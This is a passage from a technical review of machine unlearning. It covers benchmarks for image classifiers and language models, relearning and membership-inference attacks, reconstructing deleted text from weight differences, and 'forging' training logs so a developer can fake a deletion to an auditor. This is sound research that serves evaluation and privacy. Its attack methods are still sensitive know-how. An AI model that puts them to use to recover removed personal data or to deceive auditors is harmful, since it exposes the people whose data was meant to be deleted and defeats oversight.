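On CIFAR-10, SCRUB did best overall, matching the control and losing less than a point of accuracy on the other classes compared with retraining. NegGrad+ let less of the class return but lost 6.6 points. Neither result held on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning was the only one of the ten methods whose average never exceeded the control, while random relabelling and Bad Teacher exceeded it on all three datasets.

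Fine-tuning's good record depends on the test. With five real images on TinyImageNet, an average of 47.6% of the class returned after fine-tuning, against 4.2% after retraining, and all ten methods were far above the control. The averages also hide differences between classes. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the largest excess among ten classes, which was positive for fine-tuning on every dataset. This is useful for finding the worst case, but the largest of ten noisy differences will often be positive by chance.

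### Does agreement with retraining last?

Two networks can give identical outputs today and diverge as soon as training resumes. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved this for updates to the output layer. Write φ(x) for the features of photograph x. For a network with a single output, one training step of size η on photograph x₁ changes the output on another photograph x₂ by

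−η · g · (φ(x₁) · φ(x₂))

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x₁. Identical outputs give both networks the same g, but the product of the features can differ.

For example, suppose a retrained model gives two photographs the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), while an unlearned model gives them (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). With suitable output weights, the models agree on both photographs. With η = 1 and g = −0.5, a step on the first photograph leaves the retrained model's output on the second unchanged, because the dot product of their features is 0. The unlearned model's output on the second rises by 0.4, because its dot product is 0.8. For the models to keep agreeing after a step on any photograph, these dot products must match for every pair.

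Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight methods on a small vision transformer, with 20 networks per method and 20 retrained ones as a control. They deleted 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. One method, representation unlearning, looked almost perfect on accuracy:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Representation unlearning | 100.0% | 2.8% | 70.6% |
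| NegGrad+ | 97.2% | 0.0% | 67.4% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.7% |

When new output layers were fitted on the retained data alone, forget accuracy was zero for every method, including influence unlearning, which had forgotten nothing. An output layer trained without examples of a deleted class does not learn to predict that class, so this version of the test cannot show what the features contain.

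The differences appeared when the new layer's training data included half the forgotten images. Methods whose features differed more from those of retrained models generally also had forget accuracy further from that of retrained models, either above or below it. Representation unlearning had the largest mismatch in features on the forgotten images and one of the largest gaps in accuracy. None of the eight methods closely matched the retrained models' features on those images.

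Unlearning had also damaged features that retraining keeps. When given a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower, retrained models were right 90.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original models. Models unlearned with NegGrad+ scored 84.4%, those with SalUn 80.4% and those with random relabelling 75.5%. Influence unlearning came closest to retraining, at 89.7%, but only because it had barely changed the network.

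Dolgova and colleagues edited the features to test whether they caused these gaps. Restoring the features that SalUn lacked closed most of its gap on flowers, while adding random features did not. This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation alone.

Sometimes the original network never learned the features it would need to match a retrained one. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case with an easy shortcut that predicts the label throughout the data and a subtler pattern that predicts the right label in the retain set but the wrong one in the forget set. These opposite correlations cancel out in the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A retrained model learns to rely on the subtler pattern, however small the forget set is.

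Random relabelling, even with fine-tuning on the retain set, never makes this switch. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the part of the pattern that the original model lacked. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance but can take almost as long as retraining. The case is contrived, since a few forgotten examples must carry the pattern strongly enough to cancel it in all the others. But the swapped labels for cats and dogs had a similar effect on real images, and the retrained model learned a distinction that the original could not.

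### Damage near the forgotten class

Deleting a class can also harm the retained images that most resemble it. Ha and colleagues ranked the retained CIFAR-10 test images by how close their features were to the forgotten class, then measured accuracy on the closest 2%:

| Model | All retained test images | Closest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.8% |
| Retrained | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| Spotter | 94.0% | 77.2% |
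| DELETE | 94.0% | 74.4% |
| SalUn | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| NegGrad (gradient ascent) | 81.4% | 37.8% |

The original model does badly on the closest images, probably because it confuses many of them with the class to be removed. Removing that class should help, as it does in the retrained model. DELETE is within a point of the retrained model overall but almost 7 points behind it on these images.

Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own method, trains the network to keep its predictions near the forgotten class but to scatter the features of the forgotten images. It did best of the unlearning methods tested, with only 0.2% of the class returning in the five-image test. That is far below the 58.7% for a retrained model, so Spotter does not imitate retraining. Ha and colleagues say retraining is not their standard, because they want the forgotten class to be hard to restore. If a developer wants to hide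 that a deletion took place, the unusually scattered features could reveal it.

Their measure of damage reflects the same choice. Its target for slightly altered forgotten images is the original model's predictions with the forgotten class removed and the rest rescaled. If the original gives 60% to cat, 30% to dog and 10% to deer, the target after deleting cats is 75% dog and 25% deer. Lower scores are better, and retrained models score 0.238, compared with 0.166 for SalUn and 0.023 for Spotter. A low score means that the network has stayed close to the original, not that it matches a retrained one.

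### Whole classes and single photographs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from deleting whole classes. If the developer deletes one photograph of a 45-year-old, thousands of others remain, and a new output layer will probably classify the deleted one correctly whether or not the network still holds information about it. A fairer test would be to train the network again on some of the deleted photographs and check whether its accuracy on the other deleted ones rises more than it does in a model retrained without any of them.

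There is a little evidence on smaller deletions. Dolgova and colleagues removed 4.64% of the CIFAR-100 training images, chosen from 20 classes because they showed sea animals on blue backgrounds or plants on green ones. They again found that unlearning methods could change a network's features without recovering those of retrained models. But these images share an obvious pattern, unlike a random set of photographs. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who reversed the unlearning of individual examples in image classifiers by fine-tuning only on retained data.

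In a face-recognition network, each person is a class, so results on removing classes apply directly to someone who wants to be removed. Ha and colleagues deleted 500 people from such a network. In their relearning test, a network retrained without those people recognised 78.9% of their photographs, compared with 25.5% after DELETE and 7.1% after Spotter. So even full retraining does not stop a face-recognition network from quickly learning to recognise a deleted person again.

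## Do the results hold for large language models?

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of mostly web documents, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. Gradient ascent and many other unlearning methods apply directly to these models, with the loss averaged over the tokens of each text. Comparing the result with a retrained model is harder, because retraining a modern language model for a deletion request would take far too much computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers therefore rely on substitute measures and benchmark datasets.

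It is also harder to tell what the model should forget. If a private person appears in only one Wikipedia article, deleting that article from the training data may remove all the model's information about them. But information in the Harry Potter books may also reach the model through Wikipedia and social media, as Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues point out in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). A model retrained without the books would still be able to answer many questions about Harry Potter, so an unlearned model that can do the same hasn't necessarily failed.

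Researchers also use "unlearning" to mean stopping a model from helping with a topic, such as biological weapons, regardless of which documents it learned from. A model can meet that aim by refusing every question on the topic, even if its weights still encode the answers. When the aim is to remove specified texts, the unlearned model should instead behave like one that was never trained on them.

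### A retrained reference from invented authors

Researchers restore the missing comparison with a retrained model by deleting only fine-tuning data. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on all the new examples and another copy on the retain set alone. The second copy serves as the retrained model, and producing it takes little computation because they don't repeat the pretraining. This works only if the pretraining data did not already contain the information to be forgotten.

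*TOFU* therefore uses 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. In an early trial with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "shadows". For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, genre and other attributes in advance. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors.

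The main measure of forgetting is the truth ratio. For each question, it is

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a correct answer)

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. The correct answer is a paraphrase, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. Suppose the original model gives the wrong answers an average of 0.1 and the correct one 0.5, so R is 0.2. A retrained model, which has to guess, might give 0.27 and 0.30, for an R of 0.9. An unlearned model that gives 0.30 and 0.06 has an R of 5. It has overshot, because it avoids the correct answer more than a model that never saw it would.

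A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors. None of the four baseline methods in the original study unlearned effectively. An unlearned model that passes may still differ from the retrained one, especially when two authors are forgotten, because the test then uses 40 questions and can easily miss a moderate difference.

### Negative preference optimisation

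Gradient ascent fails on TOFU much as it does on images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general abilities quickly dropped to zero, while its match with the retrained model improved only briefly. They attribute this to gradient ascent, which keeps pushing the weights after the model has stopped giving the forgotten answer.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forgotten answers as rejected and needs no preferred ones. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forgotten answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

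(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight are both 1. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The push fades as the model forgets each answer. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

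Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, they reported the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled with 10%.

A push that fades still doesn't give the model a target, because it depends on the original model's probability rather than on what a retrained model would give. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared methods on TOFU at similar levels of forgetting. Gradient ascent and NPO ended at a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained model, while methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour ended at about 0.1. One of these restoration methods subtracts a weight change associated with the forget set, much as CUTS does for poisoned image classifiers. These differences in KL divergence fit the explanation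 that methods failed on images because they lacked a target.

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) has the same aim as datamodel matching. It estimates the retrained model's answers by lowering the probability of the memorised token and raising that of the alternatives the retain set supports. It then trains the model towards this estimate and repeats the process from the new model.

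Unlearning can also fail in language models in a way it can't in classifiers, because a language model can express one fact in many ways. *TULIP* (2026) found that NPO and two related methods sometimes changed only the form of an answer. They suppress the tokens of the original wording, but the model can still state the same fact if it starts the sentence differently. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the model is asked what language an invented author writes in. Unlearning lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's reply from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the key word, "English". Measures based on exact wording can therefore greatly overstate how much a model has forgotten.

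### MUSE and SemEval-2025 Task 4

MUSE, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses real and longer texts. *BLADE* (2026) describes MUSE's two collections as the Harry Potter books and 889 BBC news articles. Among other things, MUSE measures whether the model can still reproduce the forgotten texts word for word, answer questions about them, and recall the retained texts. It is useful to test the first two separately because a model may lose an article's wording but keep its content. Shi and colleagues found that unlearning made the models less useful in general.

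Papers disagree on whether the memorised text in MUSE comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. *BLADE* attributes it to pretraining, while *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) classes MUSE as a test of unlearning fine-tuning data. This matters because information from the two stages may not be equally easy to remove.

SemEval-2025 Task 4 was a public competition with 24 teams and more than 100 submissions. The organisers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise 1,387 documents. These were invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real Wikipedia biographies. Teams had to make the models forget roughly half of them. As in the NeurIPS competition, teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on documents the teams had not seen.

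The final score is the average of three numbers. The task score combines 12 measures of how well the model completes the documents and answers questions about them, with credit for forgetting one half and remembering the other. The membership score is

1 − 2·|A − 0.5|

where A is the attack score described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third number is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are the top three results for the larger model:

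| Team | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

The winner trained only small added modules, combining gradient ascent on chunks of the forget set with gradient descent on a larger sample of the retain set. ZJUKLAB merged two models that it had unlearned with different settings, so that too much forgetting in one would balance too little in the other. ZJUKLAB had the best task score of the three but almost failed the membership test.

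ZJUKLAB's low score of 0.048 could mean an attack score of either 97.6%, which would indicate too little forgetting, or 2.4%, which would indicate too much, as with Bad Teacher on images. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the low score as a sign that information remained in the model, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

The competition has no retrained model to compare the unlearned models against. The real biographies also came from OLMo's pretraining data, so even a copy fine-tuned without them would already have been trained on them. The results therefore tell us more about the conflict between forgetting, privacy and usefulness than about how close any method comes to retraining.

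### Models pretrained with and without chosen texts

Wei and colleagues built a reference for pretraining data by training pairs of models. In each pair, the "standard" model trained on ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model trained on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted at random. Each inserted text appeared between 1 and 256 times, and the researchers left other texts out entirely. The models in the largest pair each had 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, and the insertions made up only 0.016% of the perturbed model's tokens. The project took about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours, so few other groups could repeat it.

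The unlearning task was to remove half of the book passages and biographies that the largest perturbed model had seen 256 times. Ideally, the resulting model would match the standard model on that half and the perturbed model on everything else. The standard model can't be the reference for the other half because it never saw those texts either.

Wei and colleagues tried many settings of three methods. RMU and Representation Rerouting change the network's internal activations on the forgotten texts, while SatImp adjusts the forget loss token by token. All three made the model forget the chosen texts but also damaged its memory of similar texts it should have kept, so none reached the ideal, though SatImp came closest. The general pattern was the same when the retain set was the texts to be kept instead of Wikipedia articles, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

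Some texts may need little or no unlearning, like the typical images that classifiers still label correctly after being retrained without them. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of pretraining, a model with 1 billion parameters no longer showed any memory of them by the end.

### Detecting forgotten texts

The PaLM 2 experiment by Hayes and colleagues had already shown that a per-example attack can detect supposedly forgotten texts when a simpler attack suggests that unlearning succeeded. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Du, Wang and colleagues made the attack stronger by choosing harder examples. They argue that ordinary texts are so similar that a model may seem to know one it never saw. Their attack, U-LiRA+, therefore adds texts with wrong labels to the training data, such as an enthusiastic film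 review marked "negative". A model is unlikely to give the review that label unless it was trained on that example.

Du and colleagues tested four heuristic methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on two models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters. The models predicted from invented online comments whether the writer was young or old, or had a high or low income. In one test of gradient ascent, the original U-LiRA detected 21.0% of the texts before unlearning and 1.6% afterwards, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. U-LiRA+ still detected 17.2% after unlearning, and more than 70% in the worst cases. Retraining removed traces of the texts much more thoroughly.

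These results are for two-class classification with deliberately vulnerable examples, so they don't show how often an attacker could detect an ordinary document after it was removed from a chatbot. Naderloui and colleagues found that their per-example attack also worked on text generation, but only in models much smaller than commercial ones.

Du and colleagues also studied an attacker who can access the model both before and after unlearning. An attacker who sees only the loss on each text can look for texts whose loss changed sharply, and retraining does not prevent this. In one test with 64 texts, the attacker correctly identified about 28 forgotten texts with a single mistake after retraining, compared with 5 to 10 after the heuristic methods. With other ways of scoring the outputs, the heuristic methods usually leaked more than retraining.

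A business partner who holds both sets of weights can try to reconstruct the text itself. Let Δθ be the difference between the two sets of weights. The attacker starts with a random candidate text, computes the weight change g that unlearning it would cause, and adjusts the candidate to minimise

1 − (g · Δθ) / (‖g‖‖Δθ‖)

This is zero when g and Δθ point in the same direction. After one of 1,000 training texts was removed, the attack recovered 66% to 82% of that text's words from one model and 15% to 47% from the other, depending on the unlearning method. A developer who shares updated weights can therefore expose the text that someone asked to have removed. Better forgetting alone would not fix this, because the original weights still contain the information and the difference between the two sets of weights indicates what was removed.

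### Recovering facts, and a correction

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether a model still contains facts that it no longer gives in its answers. They chose facts that are hard to guess from one another and split them into five groups. After unlearning all five, they fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group recovers, unlearning had probably suppressed those facts rather than removed them.

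They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the two accuracies are 72% and 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. The questions have four choices, so random guessing would still get about 25% right, for a recovery rate of about 31% in this example.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters: training on wrong answers, a combination of gradient ascent and descent, and RMU. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when it preserved the model's other abilities. Recovery often remained high even when unlearning was aggressive enough to harm those abilities.

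They also fine-tuned the model on invented people with random birth years. At first they recovered these facts too, but then they found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they fixed the dataset, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the methods but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning, so the two methods seem to have removed most of the information. The results for pretraining knowledge did not change.

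The test can recover facts that remain in the weights, so the failed recovery is not just a weakness of the test. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger trained the first half of the network's layers on the birthdays and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts must have remained in the weights. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

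Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that delete fine-tuning data, such as TOFU, will make unlearning look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports their suspicion. In its tests, models that handle both images and text forgot pretraining knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. But a model may also store unrelated random facts in a way that makes them easier to remove. Deeb and Roger's birthdays were both random and fine-tuned, so that dataset alone can't separate the two explanations.

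Recovering pretraining knowledge also doesn't show that any particular document still influences the model. Many documents give the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so a model retrained without one of them would still know it. Deeb and Roger's result shows that these methods hide facts, which matters most to a developer who wants a fact removed from the model altogether.

### Do the tests reteach the model?

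Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many such tests can't show whether unlearning worked. One problem is that the test may teach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose markedly, although it had never seen them. The invented authors must share patterns that help a model guess, despite the efforts to vary them.

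Prompts can carry information too. One attack optimises a string of 100 tokens to put in front of every question. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers the attack recovered on a biology test would take about 1,430. This shows only that the answers would fit, but some could enter the string because the attack uses the original model to optimise it. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a model overfitted to the test, and it raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

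Results also vary with the form of the question. After the prompt attack, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3%. In another test, NPO made the correct answer harder to get from the model as a multiple-choice option but easier to get as free text. Most of these experiments are about suppressing a topic, but the same problems can affect tests of data removal.

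The criticism most weakens relearning tests on TOFU that lack a retrained control. It affects TOFU's own comparison less, because the retrained model learned from the same remaining authors and can use the same patterns. If those patterns help the retrained model guess, they raise the standard that the unlearned model has to match.

Deeb and Roger's main result probably holds as well. They had a control for the birthdays but not for pretraining knowledge, since no version of Llama 3 lacks it. Instead, they had to choose facts that reveal little about each other. This is convincing for historical dates, because learning when Juan Carlos became king doesn't reveal when Pac-Man came out, but less certain for their other datasets, where questions may be more closely related. They measured recovery only with multiple-choice questions, so a model might recover less when answering in its own words.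 Still, a model that picks the right year far more often than chance has kept some information about it. Reteaching can't explain the failure to recover the birthdays, because it would have raised accuracy, though a different attack or question format might still recover them.

U-LiRA+ and the Hubble experiments involve no fine-tuning of the unlearned model and no prompt optimisation, so they can't reteach it the data. The point about question formats limits what U-LiRA+ shows about text generation, but it matters less for Hubble, where the methods failed both on the probability of book passages and on multiple-choice questions about people. Hubble is therefore the best evidence that the failures seen in image classifiers extend to pretraining data, although it covers only three methods and texts that the model was trained on 256 times.

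A person who asks for deletion may appear in only one document. When Wei and colleagues ran standard membership inference attacks on the largest model before any unlearning, they could almost perfectly identify texts the model had been trained on 256 times. For texts it had been trained on once, the attack scores were only 52% to 58%, too low to check whether a deletion worked.

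## Is a retrained model the right standard?

Most of the tests so far use retrained models as the standard for correct unlearning. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that comparison with a retrained model cannot prove that a particular model has forgotten an example, because training can reach the same weights with or without that example.

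### The same weights from different data

Networks usually train on small groups of examples called batches. Each step averages the gradients of the examples in one batch and uses that average to update the weights. Different batches can have the same average.

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts the same age, w, for everyone. If the loss on a person of age x is (w − x)²/2, the gradient is w − x. At w = 20, two batches give

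| Ages in the batch | Gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 | −10 and −30 | −20 |
| 38 and 42 | −18 and −22 | −20 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves w from 20 to 22. The two batches also give the same update at every other value of w, because both average gradients equal w − 40. If the 30-year-old asks for deletion, the developer can claim to have used the second batch, and the final weight will be consistent with that claim.

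In a real network, a replacement batch has to match the average gradient for many weights at once. This is easier with large batches. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the probability that the average over b examples is at least t away from its mean is at most σ²/(bt²). With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and t = 0.1, that is 10%. Two random batches then have average gradients within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time, and the developer can try many batches to find a close match.

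Thudi and colleagues turn this into a way of faking a deletion, which they call forging:

1. During training, the developer keeps a log of the weights before each step and the batch used. An auditor can check the log by redoing each step and comparing the result with the next recorded weights, within a small tolerance for rounding errors.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds every step whose batch contained the photograph.
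3. For each of these steps, the developer draws many batches from the retain set and picks the one that comes closest to the recorded result.
4. The developer writes the new batches into the log and leaves the weights alone.

They tried this on single training steps of LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the distance between the forged and recorded weights was only about 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew the replacements from just 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

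Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same weights can count as both "unlearned" and "not unlearned", so inspecting a model can't establish whether its developer unlearned an example. The developer has to show that the unlearning procedure removes an example's influence, and then provide evidence of having run it.

### Forgeries can leave traces

*Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* replies that an auditor could detect the existing forgeries. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) make the case at greater length in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. When they honestly reran training steps of a LeNet with batches of 1,000 on the same graphics processor, the weights differed by only about 10⁻⁸, so an error of 10⁻⁶ is not negligible. Across four kinds of network, replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as those of honest reruns in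 the two more precise number formats they tested, and about 100 times as large in the least precise.

Forging is easier when the developer has to replace only one example in a batch, as is usual for a single deletion request. The error was then about ten to nearly 100,000 times that of an honest rerun, though at the least precise format it was sometimes no larger. Examples with low loss are the easiest to replace because they barely affect the step. But the developer has to forge every step that used the example, including early ones, when its loss was probably still high.

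The auditor also has to choose a tolerance. In one test, an honest rerun on a different processor was off by about 10⁻⁶. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the auditor would reject that honest developer, but with one of 10⁻⁶, the auditor might accept forgeries as good as those of Thudi and colleagues.

Some theoretical results help the auditor. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step, and an auditor can check these conditions on saved weights. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, two different single examples never have the same gradient. Larger batches can have exact substitutes, but these may contain impossible pixel values, and nobody has an efficient way to find valid ones. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show that the examples that can imitate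 a given gradient make up a tiny share of all possible data. They argue that a forger would have to use unusual examples, which statistical tests could pick out. This argument doesn't help if the retain set already contains a near-copy of the deleted photograph.

These replies weaken the attack, but most of the conclusion still holds. They all require the auditor to have the training log and be able to rerun its steps, so they make it easier to audit the procedure. An auditor who has only the final weights can't use any of them.

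### Comparing many runs

Definitions that compare many training runs avoid part of the problem, because (ε, δ)-unlearning requires unlearning and retraining to produce each kind of model about equally often. A developer who picks batches afterwards to reproduce the old weights has not shown that ordinary retraining would often produce those weights.

Thudi and colleagues anticipate this, noting that one could change how training samples batches until the forged logs were as common as the real ones. But that would be a different training algorithm, and the definition holds the algorithm fixed. Their claim that forging invalidates all existing approximate unlearning therefore seems too strong.

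Their point about audits still holds, because an outside auditor usually sees only one model. Suppose 70% of retrained models have some property, compared with 5% of unlearned ones. A model without the property might still be one of the 30% of retrained models that lack it. To learn these percentages, the auditor would need the data, the code and enough computing power to repeat the procedure many times. Cryptographic proofs of unlearning are one attempt to provide evidence about the procedure without giving the auditor all of this.

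### The people who stay in the data

A developer who retrains perfectly can also harm people who never asked for deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this with the median. Suppose five people are aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a website publishes their median age, 40. When the 60-year-old leaves, the site recalculates and publishes the lower of the two middle values, 30, which is the exact age of someone who stayed.

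Because an exact median is arguably a poor choice for private data, Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy. Rerunning the algorithm from scratch after each deletion still leaks almost the whole dataset.

The dataset contains real records and dummy records, and the attacker owns the dummies. The algorithm must answer questions about the real records, such as how many people in a certain group have a certain illness. The number of dummies determines which questions it must answer, so each time the attacker deletes one, the algorithm may have to answer a new set of questions.

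A few such answers reveal little, but many together can reveal individual records. For example, if one of Ann and Bob has the illness, one of Bob and Carl has it, and two of Ann and Carl have it, then Ann and Carl are ill and Bob is not. The answers in the actual attack are approximate, but together they still let the attacker reconstruct nearly every record. The number of dummies the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

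The task is artificial, and the attack doesn't show that a retrained image classifier would leak this much. It shows that a definition that perfect retraining satisfies can't guarantee the privacy of those who remain. (The added exposure of retained images that Hayes and colleagues measured probably came from extra training on them.)

Cohen and colleagues instead require that someone who knows only the first published output and the deleted records be able to simulate all later outputs, so that these reveal nothing more about the people who stayed. An exact sum meets this requirement. If the published total is 5,000 and a person with a value of 50 leaves, anyone who knows that value can work out the new total of 4,950. A public bulletin board where users can delete their own posts also meets it.

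The requirement also allows approximate medians. To compute one, the developer counts the people in each age range once, with added noise, and then subtracts those who leave. The same approach works for algorithms that use the data only through a few sums. Cao and Yang designed the first unlearning method for algorithms of this kind. Cohen and colleagues do not extend this approach to training deep networks.

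The new definition is not a replacement for forgetting, because a developer could satisfy it by publishing the median once and ignoring every deletion request. There would then be no later output to learn from. The definition also deliberately leaves out the risk to the deleted person, whose value anyone can find by subtracting the new total from the old one. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that this risk extends to simple models such as linear regressions, where deleted records can be reconstructed almost perfectly.

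Retraining may fail to protect the deleted person even when nobody saved the earlier model. *Forget Unlearning* considers deletion requests that depend on what a model has already revealed. Suppose Bob withdraws his data only because a published model exposed something about Alice. If Alice then withdraws too, Bob's absence from the data still reveals something about her record, and a retrained model can reflect it.

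### When the right change is no change

A method that does nothing can match retraining when the examples to be forgotten had little influence on the network, as with the typical CIFAR-10 images. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) accepts this consequence. It proposes the name "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and keeps "unlearning" for removing the whole concept behind them.

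Counting no change as success is reasonable for a privacy request, since a person has little reason to object if their data had no influence on the model. But it makes such deletions hard to test. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) notes that removing a single example is unlikely to cause a statistically significant change in a network's features, and leaves testing such deletions as an open problem.

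Small influences can also add up. If the training data contain two copies of an unusual photograph, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both changes the network's answer. A developer who handles the deletion requests separately and judges each against the original data could wrongly do nothing both times.

### The reference depends on how one retrains

Near-copies also affect the retrained model. In one experiment in *Data Duplication* (2025), duplicates of the forgotten data stayed in the retain set, and the retrained model was right on 72.2% of the forgotten examples, compared with 67.8% of test examples. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the request. If the copies show the same person, that person would presumably want them all removed, but if they are similar photographs of two people, the second person's data should stay. Retraining has a similar problem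 with poisoned data, because it fails if the developer has found only some of the bad examples.

The random seed matters too, and for many unlearning methods it matters more than for retraining. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 original models for each image-classification setting and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. Many papers start from a single original model and repeat only the unlearning. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

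(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning run. For a method called UNSIR, these averaged 38.6 and 22.9 for accuracy on a forgotten class, in squared percentage points. Ten runs from one model leave a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten models leaves 2.5. SSD gives the same result every time it starts from the same model, so repeating it adds no information at all.

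The gap from retraining can vary widely as a result. In *SUPREME* (2026), random relabelling on a ResNet-18 fell short of the retrained model's accuracy by an average of 48.9 points, with a standard deviation of 34.0 over ten seeds. The seed also determined which examples to forget, so differences between the original models account for only part of the spread.

An evaluator can account for random seeds by training many models and averaging the results, but other training choices have no obvious set of alternatives to average over. Suppose a developer trained on 10,000 photographs for ten epochs and must now delete 1,000. Retraining for ten epochs takes 10% fewer steps than before, while keeping the same number of steps means more passes over each remaining photograph. Both are retraining, but they can produce different models. If the developer originally chose the learning rate by experimenting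 on all the data, a model retrained at that rate may still be slightly influenced by the deleted photographs.

When a model learns in stages, as most language models do, the order of those stages affects the result of unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders and then unlearned one of them. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the forgotten answers by only 0.18 when the model had learned them last, but by 5.3 to 7.9 when it had learned them earlier.

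Yu and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression, gradient ascent makes two models trained on data in different orders diverge exponentially, so they can't both keep matching one retrained model. Even if each model were compared with one retrained in its own data order, enough ascent would push at least one of them away from its target. But the theorem doesn't rule out success for a method that stops early.

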